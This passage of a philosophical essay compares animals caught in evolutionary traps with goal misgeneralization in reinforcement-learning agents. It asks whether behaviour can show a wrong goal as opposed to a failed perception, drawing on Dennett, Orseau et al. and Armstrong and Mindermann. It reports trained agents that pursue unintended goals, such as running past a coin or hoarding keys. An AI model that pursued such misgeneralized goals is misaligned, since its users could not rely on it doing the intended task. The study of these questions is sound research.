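Shah and colleagues use a similar test to avoid attributing goals too easily. In their examples of goal misgeneralization, they look for a non-trivial task that the system performs almost optimally in the new setting. This rules out "move as I am moving" as the moth's goal, because it is trivial. "Reach the lamp" is a real task, but insects that circle, stall and crash do it badly. "Keep your back to the light" fits much better, because the insects' lean closely followed the lamp.

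The goal "stay upright, taking the brightest direction to be up" fits the same movements just as well. Dennett accepts that this can happen. In *Real Patterns*, he imagines two people who bet on the next item in a series, each using a different pattern. Both allow for their own rate of error, and both get rich. There may be no reason to call one right and the other wrong. His test can therefore show that some goal describes a pattern in the moth's behaviour, but not which goal.

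Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter criterion, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a given pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short computer program should be able to do the interpreting. This would exclude far-fetched interpretations of the moth, which would need long programs full of special cases. But it doesn't help us choose between these two interpretations, because a very short program could translate the insect's lean into either "where it wants the light" or "where it takes up to be".

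### A robot that shoots at blue

A different objection is that goals are unnecessary once we know the mechanism. The entomologist John S. Kennedy argued in *The New Anthropomorphism* (1992) that describing animals in terms of purposes leads scientists to mistake the function of a behaviour for its cause. For example, an insect tilts because light falls on its eyes, while the benefit its ancestors got from staying upright explains why the reflex spread. Kennedy accepted the language of purposes as a way to think of hypotheses, as long as nobody took it literally.

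In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), Scott Alexander similarly argues that an imaginary robot only carries out a behaviour, and that the goal of ridding the world of blue things belonged to the people who built it. The robot moves forward, sweeps its camera across the scene, and fires a laser at anything that registers as blue enough. Anyone watching would attribute the goal to the robot. But when a grey projector produces a blue hologram, the robot shoots at the hologram on every visit and ignores the projector. If someone puts a colour-inverting lens on its camera, it doesn't resist, and afterwards it shoots at yellow things.

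One could defend the claim that the robot has a goal by making the goal more complicated, such as "minimize whatever looks blue at the moment, except holograms". Alexander compares this to overfitting, which means fitting a curve so closely to every data point that it no longer explains anything. The same objection applies to the moth's supposed goal, since "keep your back to the brightest region" needs an exception for a low moon.

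In the comments on Alexander's post, Wei Dai describes a second robot that behaves like the first but does have a goal. It represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and prefers fewer blue cells. This robot compares outcomes, yet it too would waste its laser on the hologram, because its picture of the world is too crude to include projectors. The first robot's behaviour therefore doesn't show that it has no goal. If it has none, we know that because Alexander told us its program. Nobody has the moth's program, although the simulated insect showed that a search-free controller would be enough to produce the moth's behaviour.

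Dennett replies that a complete account of the mechanism can still leave something out. He imagines Martians who can use physics alone to predict a stockbroker's every movement, including how his fingers will move when he phones in an order for 500 shares. If they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern. It also doesn't matter to Dennett whether the broker's brain contains explicit rules of reasoning, just as a bird's wing doesn't have to contain the principles of aerodynamics.

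That argument works best when there are many ways of doing the same thing, and Bennett makes this a requirement in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs. Physiologists are unlikely to find anything common to all these episodes and absent from other behaviour, so the goal of getting food unifies facts that no single mechanism does. A thermostat doesn't meet the requirement, because one mechanism accounts for everything its "goal" explains, and neither does Alexander's robot. *Stentor* has a better claim to having a goal, because it has four ways of dealing with the grains.

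Denis Walsh, who is among the philosophers recently reviving the idea that organisms are agents, makes a similar demand in *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution* (2015). He holds that an agent has a repertoire of possible responses and uses those that suit its goal in the circumstances. Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea set a weaker requirement in work published in 2021. They count a system as goal-directed if it can reach the same result from different starting points and return to its course after a disturbance. They argue that a larger field around the system guides it, as a food gradient guides a swimming bacterium. The moth may well meet this standard, but its direction comes from the pattern of light around it. A lamp changes that pattern without changing the moth, so the moth need not have a wrong goal inside it.

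Taken alone, the dorsal light response fails Bennett's requirement, since a single rule for turning covers everything the insect does at the lamp. But some insects can also stay more or less upright in the dark or above a white lamp, using other cues. These cases and flight under an open sky have the upright posture in common, but not light on the insect's back. So if the insect's control of posture has a goal, the goal is to be upright, and the insect at the lamp is wrong about which way is up.

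The same argument would give turtle hatchlings the goal of reaching the open sea, since they use different cues to get there on land and in the water. But Kennedy's warning applies here, because selection could have put together several separate mechanisms that each helped hatchlings reach the sea. The sea would then explain why hatchlings have these mechanisms without being the goal of any of them. The evidence that one mechanism takes over from another at the water's edge fits that description. An insect's cues for "up" seem more closely connected, because they compete to control the same movement at the same time.

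The wasp and robot stories may appeal to people partly because of how viewers perceive control. Keijzer cites a 2003 experiment in which people watched moving shapes that normally look alive. The shapes stopped looking alive when the viewers could start the display themselves. He suggests that the wasp likewise stops looking like an agent because the experimenter seems to control her completely. A street lamp controls a moth just as completely, but the impression that the moth is a machine is not evidence about what goes on inside it.

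### Predictions inside the trap

The third objection is specific to evolutionary traps. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett justifies applying the intentional stance to animals by appealing to natural selection. He argues that if we landed on another planet, we could expect the creatures that had evolved there to respond to the more common events around them in ways that normally help them survive and reproduce. We could therefore work out what they ought to want and notice, and predict their behaviour from that. But a trap is by definition a situation in which the normal response no longer helps, so this justification fails in the cases where we want to use the stance.

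A moth flying over a brightly lit sheet on the ground turns over and dives. An observer who knows about the dorsal light response can predict this using the design stance. Someone who assumes instead that the moth wants to live and mate, and can see what is in front of it, will wrongly predict that it flies on. Likewise, only someone who knows that the goose's pull is a fixed pattern would expect her to finish it without the egg.

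A defender of the intentional stance can reply that the first observer attributed the wrong beliefs to the moth. Dennett allows for false beliefs if we can explain how they arose, usually from true ones. Someone may falsely believe that there is a snake on a bar stool because he correctly believes that he seems to see one. On this account, the moth is mistaken because the brightest direction, which has nearly always been up, is now down. A moth that wants to stay in the air and believes that up is towards the sheet will turn over, so the corrected attribution predicts the dive.

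This reply is weak because the observer had to study the reflex to find out which false belief to supply. The observer made the prediction from the design stance and added the belief afterwards, like the lectern's wish to stay where it was. Attributing the false belief is useful only if it helps the observer predict something that the reflex doesn't. For example, the observer might predict that an insect with a false "up" also misdirects other movements that depend on which way is up, such as lowering its legs to land. If only the lean were affected, there would be no reason to speak of a belief.

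The intentional stance also doesn't determine which correction to make when a prediction fails. Dennett observes that when a rational agent surprises us, we first suppose that it lacked some information or weighs its goals differently, rather than immediately deciding that it is irrational. For the moth, the first correction is that it mistakes the direction of the light for up, and the second is that it wants light on its back. The stance was supposed to help us choose between these two descriptions, but either one correctly predicts what the moth does in the trap itself.

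### What each side must say about the moth

Someone who attributes goals in Dennett's way can say that a moth has a goal even though it doesn't compare outcomes, just as they can say this of a thermostat. But the goal has to fit all of the animal's behaviour, including what it does under the moon and in the dark, and it has to predict more than a description of the movements would. On the present evidence, "stay upright" meets these conditions better than "keep your back to the light".

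Defenders of Dennett's view also have to accept that the question of whether a moth has a wrong goal or a false belief may have no answer. When people deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, the intentional stance yields no stable interpretation, and Dennett says that there is then no fact of the matter about exactly what they believe and want. He would have to say the same about a moth if both attributions continued to predict its behavior equally well. It would still be an objective fact that the moth turns over when the light comes from below.

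Critics such as Kennedy and Alexander can say that the moth has no goal and so cannot have the wrong one. On their view, a mechanism is operating as it always has, but in surroundings where it no longer performs its function. This position is coherent and may be the best one for an isolated reflex.

The view that the absence of search rules out goals is harder to defend if it applies only to animals. The agent that ran past the coin may not have compared outcomes, so on this view the standard example of goal misgeneralization may not have involved a goal. A critic could answer that the agent reached the end of thousands of different levels, past different obstacles, whereas the moth at the lamp only tilts its body. But that answer, like Bennett's account, makes having a goal depend on how many different ways an animal can pursue it, and wasps do rather well on that test.

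The critics must also give up the rival description, that the moth is wrong about which way is up. If they say this, they credit the moth with something like a belief, and the mechanism contains nothing like a belief, just as it contains no desire for light. A consistent critic can say only that the moth's reflex responds to brightness, and that beside a lamp brightness no longer shows which way is up.

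## Whether behaviour can separate a wrong goal from a failed perception

The distinction between a wrong goal and a lost ability comes from machine learning, but researchers in that field have trouble applying it to their own programs. Langosco and colleagues class the behaviour of the agent that ran past the coin as a failure of goals, yet they also write that the agent "might not recognize the coin" once the coin has moved, which would be a failure of perception.

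Their other experiments have the same ambiguity. They trained one agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and when they then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it usually went to the gem. It may have been seeking yellow things, or it may have been seeking the line and mistaken the gem for it.

Another agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, and researchers tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the tests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless, which looks like a wrong goal. But occasionally it also spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. In those episodes, it seems to have misperceived something.

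Langosco and colleagues say that reinforcement learning allows a formal distinction between capabilities and goals, because capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works and goals roughly correspond to the reward. Recognising a coin doesn't clearly belong to either, because an agent needs to recognise coins both to predict what will happen and to tell which outcomes are good.

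Even an agent that can see its whole environment may be hard to classify. Shah and colleagues trained one on a fully visible grid where apples earned points, monsters cost points, and shields protected against monsters. Its training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time. In longer episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, and this agent then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, but an agent whose only goal was apples would do much the same if it expected more monsters.

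### Rulers and tumours

The problem is more acute with the classifier that learned to detect snow instead of wolves, because it only labels pictures. Shah and colleagues give a similar medical example, a program that was more likely to classify a skin lesion as malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. They say one can interpret the program as having the goal of detecting rulers.

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, uses the same program to show how a wrong goal can also cause a loss of ability. A program that predicts malignancy competently from rulers will do so poorly in more varied photographs. She concludes that the two kinds of failure are often hard to tell apart.

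Hadshar also argues that the published examples can't show conclusively that a system has learned a wrong goal, because researchers have observed only the systems' behaviour. Victoria Krakovna, who worked on the paper by Shah and colleagues, told her that "goal misgeneralization" may be a shorthand, and that a system might just be following the wrong heuristic. Hadshar allows that the difference may not matter in practice, because a capable system that behaves as though it has the wrong goal is a problem for its users whatever its internal workings.

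### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues take their formal test for goal-directed behaviour from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. An observer can describe a system as a "device", by specifying directly how it responds to each input, or as an "agent", by specifying a goal and assuming that the system mostly does whatever serves that goal best.

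Some systems are better described as agents and others as devices. "It wants to reach the ground" is a poor account of a falling stone, because it doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. But a neural network that plays the board game Go is easier to describe as an agent. Described as a device, it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts much of what it does.

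To compare the two, the observer calculates how probable the system's path, *τ*, would be under each kind of description. No single goal or device gets to represent its kind. The observer takes a weighted average over all the goals *u* on a list, and another over all the devices *d*:

*M*(agent) = Σ *w*(*u*) *P*(*τ* | *u*)

*M*(device) = Σ *w*(*d*) *P*(*τ* | *d*)

The weights in each sum add up to 1. If the observer starts out thinking that agents and devices are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

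*P*(agent | *τ*) = *M*(agent) / (*M*(agent) + *M*(device)).

Averaging prevents either explanation from being favoured just because it includes more descriptions. In the grid where Orseau and colleagues tested this, a device responds only to what is in the square ahead and which way it last moved. That makes 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion rulebooks assigning a move to every situation. One of them will fit almost any short path, but it has a tiny weight in the average. The goal explanation includes only four goals, one for each of four coloured balloons.

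The test classed a system that ran in circles for 25 steps as almost certainly a device, and did the same for one that followed the walls. It gave a probability of about 0.999 that a system that went straight to a balloon was an agent. Another system took 66 steps to reach a balloon when 36 would have been enough, and the test still classed it as an agent because a device would have had trouble reaching the balloon at all.

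Langosco and colleagues then applied the test to the two kinds of failure. They generated paths on a grid to imitate each kind, without training any agents. For the goal failure, they moved the target and generated the shortest path to its old position. For the capability failure, they imagined a system that had memorised one route, started it somewhere else, and had it move at random unless it stumbled on that route. In this table, a smaller number in the middle columns means a better prediction:

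| Path | −log probability, agents | −log probability, devices | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal failure | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The test clearly separates these two paths, but that was easy because one is purposeful and the other mostly random. It doesn't include the harder case of a system whose goal is to reach the target's real position but which believes the target hasn't moved. That system would take the same shortest path to the old position, and so get the same score of 0.9999. The framework of Orseau and colleagues allows for this case, because it lets an agent have an imperfect model of its environment. A high score shows that a path makes sense as the pursuit of something, which is equally true of a mayfly that wants polarized light and one that mistakes a road for a stream.

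The score also depends on which descriptions the observer includes. On this grid, a moth's circling would probably count as a device's behaviour and a hatchling's straight crawl to a lamp as an agent's. But the grid's devices can't sense a balloon from a distance. If they could, "move towards the balloon" would be a short rulebook that predicted the straight run as well as any goal. Likewise, none of the four goals resembles "keep your back to the light", so the observer couldn't detect that goal in an animal that had it.

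Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer. They also consider a very general observer who allows for every device a computer could simulate and gives shorter programs more weight. This observer can describe any agent as a device by adding a fixed piece of code that works out what the agent would do. The extra length has an upper limit, so no record, however long, would make the device description hopelessly unlikely. They suggest also penalising devices that take a long time to compute.

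### Degrees of goal-directedness

Later work measures how goal-directed a system is, rather than sorting systems into two classes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) starts with a utility function, which assigns a score to outcomes. For each achievable average score, it considers the policy that reaches that score while otherwise behaving as randomly as possible. These policies range from aimless to nearly perfect. The method finds the one that best predicts the system's behaviour, and the better the prediction, the more goal-directed the system is with respect to that utility function. The paper gives procedures for both known and unknown utility functions.

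A biologist could in principle calculate one score for "reach water" and another for "reach light". The scores would differ only if the animal's record included situations where reaching water and reaching light required different movements. If the light had always been at the water, the scores would be the same.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids. The paper tries more complex environments and considers the mechanism inside a policy as well as its behaviour. The counterpart in animals would be recording from nerves. In toads, such recordings revealed much about the mechanism but did not establish what its signal means.

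### Dividing behaviour into a goal and a way of pursuing it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observing behaviour can't separate a wrong goal from a failed perception without further assumptions, however much of it we observe. They studied programs that try to infer what people want by watching them. Because people make systematic mistakes, such a program has to infer a reward function, which represents what the person wants, together with a "planner", which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all of the person's biases and false beliefs.

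Even if the program knows the person's entire policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation, any reward function fits that policy when paired with a suitable planner. This is because a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever reward function it is given.

A mayfly's behaviour can be divided up in the same way:

| What the mayfly wants | How it turns this into behaviour |
|---|---|
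| To lay on water | Treats strongly polarized surfaces as water |
| To lay on strongly polarized surfaces | Makes no mistakes |
| To avoid strongly polarized surfaces | Always does the opposite of what it wants |
| Nothing | Does what mayflies do regardless |

The possibilities in all four rows can produce the same behaviour on every road, stream and sheet of plastic. If they do, no choice experiment can distinguish them.

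Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out silly ones like those in the last two rows, as Armstrong and Mindermann show. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Since the two together produce the policy, this program can't be much shorter than the shortest one that describes the policy directly. But some silly pairs need a program hardly longer than that. For example, the reward function might give one point for doing whatever the policy does, and the planner might take whichever action earns the most points immediately. This pair is among the simplest possible, but we can't learn from it what the person wants.

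Choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a planner and reward function fit the behaviour, so does the pair with both reversed, in which the person wants the opposite and always acts against those wants. The program for the reversed pair is only slightly longer.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language with a very short name for the right answer. The authors also conjecture that a sensible account of a human being is more complex than the silly ones, mainly because people have many biases, each of which varies in strength from one situation to another. That argument is weaker for a mayfly, whose sensible descriptions may be about as short as the silly ones. But the sensible descriptions would still be no shorter than their opposites, and simplicity would still give no reason to choose between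 the first two rows of the table.

People can judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", ideas about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions can't come from observation alone.

For biologists, an obvious candidate for an animal's goal is whatever its ancestors needed. The paper mentions a similar idea for people, that behaviour which looks irrational now might be rational in an ancestral environment, but objects that this would be extremely difficult to work out and that human goals are certainly not the same as evolution's. The assumption is more tempting for a mayfly, because its eggs need water. But someone who assumes that the mayfly wants water has already decided that it misperceives the road, so they can't use its behaviour there as evidence that it does.

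### A walk towards a light

Experiments can still be informative once we have made some assumptions. Imagine an animal that lives where lights have always marked water. One night a researcher puts a light on dry ground, and the animal walks to it. There are three explanations:

- The *water-seeker* wants water and believes that the light marks it.
- The *light-seeker* wants to reach the light.
- The *reflex walker* turns towards light automatically.

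Suppose we begin by giving each explanation a probability of one third. All three predict the walk equally well, so watching it, even a hundred times with the same light, doesn't change those probabilities.

Now the researcher puts a dish of water beside the path, close enough for the animal to smell, and the animal walks past it. A water-seeker should usually stop, so suppose it would walk past only 10% of the time, while a light-seeker or a reflex walker would do so 90% of the time. The animal is now nine times as likely to be a light-seeker as a water-seeker, but it is still equally likely to be a light-seeker or a reflex walker.

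To test whether an animal is pursuing a goal or walking toward the light by reflex, the researcher puts up a glass fence with a gap that the animal can reach only by first walking away from the light. Suppose an animal pursuing either water or light would go round the fence 80% of the time, while a reflex walker would do so only 10% of the time because it would keep pushing against the glass.

| | Water-seeker | Light-seeker | Reflex walker |
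|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After it walks to the light | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After it passes the water | 5% | 47% | 47% |
| If it then goes round the fence | 9% | 81% | 10% |
| If it stays pressed against the glass | 2% | 18% | 80% |

This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, even though behaviour has now favoured one goal over another, because the invented percentages contain the assumptions they say we need. When we assumed that a water-seeker would stop at the dish nine times out of ten, we also assumed that it notices the smell, understands it, and lets it outweigh the light.

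An *inattentive water-seeker* wants water but ignores smells when it can see a light, so it passes the dish 90% of the time and goes round the fence 80% of the time, like the light-seeker. If we include it with the same starting probability as the others, it and the light-seeker each end up with a probability of about 45%. More tests with the dish and the fence would leave them equally probable.

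To check whether the animal can smell the water, the researcher could turn off the light and see whether it finds the dish when thirsty. Finding the dish would show that it can, but its response to light might still suppress its other senses, as Kriska and colleagues suggested for mayflies. To rule that out, the researcher would need a sign that the animal detected the water *while the light was on*, such as a pause, a turn of the head or a signal in its nerves.

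Repeating the test may also add less evidence than it seems to. If the animal passes the dish twice, the odds rise to 81 to 1 only if water-seekers that miss the water the first time are no more likely than others to miss it the second time. If instead one water-seeker in ten has no sense of smell and always passes the dish, while the rest always stop, the odds after two passes would be about 8 to 1, slightly lower than after one.

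### Changing the cue

Biologists can intervene on a real animal in several ways, some much better than others at separating a wrong goal from a failed perception.

Restoring the old relation between the cue and what it signalled is the weakest test, because normal behaviour should return whether the animal had a wrong goal or failed to perceive, as it did for insects under a diffuse canopy of light. The test is useful mainly for detecting lasting effects. If the animal still goes wrong afterwards, as the loggerhead hatchlings did after their long crawl towards a light, something in the animal has changed.

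Moving the cue shows whether it still controls the behaviour, as switching lamps did for the orbiting insects. It can also distinguish between two possible goals, as the permeable wall did in CoinRun. But an animal that wants the cue and one that mistakes it for something else should both follow it when it moves.

### Adding evidence or changing what the animal needs

Giving the animal accurate information through a second sense is a better test, like the dish of water in the invented example. The wet and dry trays would do this for mayflies, and the reports of hatchlings that left the surf and crawled back towards lights describe a natural version. If the animal corrects itself, that is good evidence that it wanted the real thing. If it doesn't, there are at least three possibilities: it doesn't want the real thing, it can't sense it, or it senses it but gives the false cue more weight.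 Only the last would count as a wrong goal merely because of how the animal weighs its cues.

A researcher can also change the animal's motivation. If the animal in the example drinks its fill before the walk, it should lose interest in the light if its goal was water, but not if its goal was the light itself. But natural selection could also have produced a reflex that operates only in thirsty animals, so a loss of interest would not prove that the goal was water. Mayflies preferred black plastic only while they were breeding, which shows that the response is tied to breeding but not that the mayfly represents water.

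The result would be more persuasive if a thirsty animal followed lights, damp smells and the sound of a stream, switched between them when one was missing, and stopped following any of them after drinking. This behaviour would nearly meet Bennett's requirement that a goal unify responses that share no single mechanism.

### Allowing the animal to learn

Animals caught by false cues often don't learn to correct their behaviour. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* explains that an animal must perceive a cue, respond to it, experience the outcome and adjust its behaviour, and that learning can fail at any of these steps. This complicates what seems like the most natural test of whether an animal has made a mistake, which is to see whether it corrects itself when it discovers the truth.

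Fathead minnows in cloudy water can't see new predators well enough to learn to respond to them. Other animals perceive the cue but never experience the outcome. A frog may leave a pond after laying her eggs, and if the pond dries up early, she won't know that the tadpoles died. A mayfly that lays her eggs on asphalt doesn't find out what happens to them either. In some traps, an animal gets only one chance, either because the mistake is fatal or because it makes that choice once in its life.

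An animal can also experience a bad outcome without drawing the right conclusion from it. If a food has varied widely in quality but been good on average, the animal may be unable to tell several bad meals in a row from bad luck. The review calls this the partial reinforcement effect. Some cues provoke such a strong fixed response that the animal never finds out whether they are harmless. A sudden loud noise may make it flee more readily each time, so it doesn't stay to learn that nothing follows.

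None of these animals necessarily has a wrong goal, so a failure to learn is poor evidence for one. The seabirds in the review are better candidates. Gannets and some other species have learned to follow fishing boats and eat the waste fish thrown overboard, which is easy to get but unsuitable for their chicks. According to the review, they probably would not give this up, because they would have to learn to avoid something rewarding. These birds correctly perceive the fish as food, and it satisfies them, but what they pursue no longer matches what their chicks need.

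Successful learning is ambiguous too. Northern quolls, small Australian marsupials, can die from eating large cane toads. A quoll that survives eating a small toad may then avoid large ones as well. It may have learned that toads are not food, which would correct a belief, or lost its appetite for them, which would change a goal, and it stops eating toads in both cases. By Shah and colleagues' test, such quick learning shows that the quoll was capable of avoiding toads all along.

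Finding out which outcome the animal learns from would be more revealing. In the invented example, a researcher could let two groups of thirsty animals walk to a light night after night, with water at the light for only one group. If the animals are seeking the light itself, both groups should keep coming. If only the group that finds no water stops coming, the water must matter. Habituation, in which an animal stops responding to something it has met many times, would not explain this difference because it should affect both groups.

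Even this would not prove that the animal has water in mind as it walks. Drinking might reinforce whatever the animal did just before, so that a reflex grows stronger in one group and fades in the other. Water would then determine which responses the animal keeps, much as reward does when researchers train a program, but each walk could still be automatic.

How an animal behaves after following a false cue might help to distinguish a wrong goal from a failed perception. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* separates reversal learning, in which a familiar cue changes its value, from set shifting, in which the animal has to use different cues to predict the same outcome. An animal that stopped walking to lights might only have lost a habit, but one that found no water at the light and promptly began to search by smell was probably looking for water all along. According to the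 review, little is known about how often animals make such shifts in the wild.
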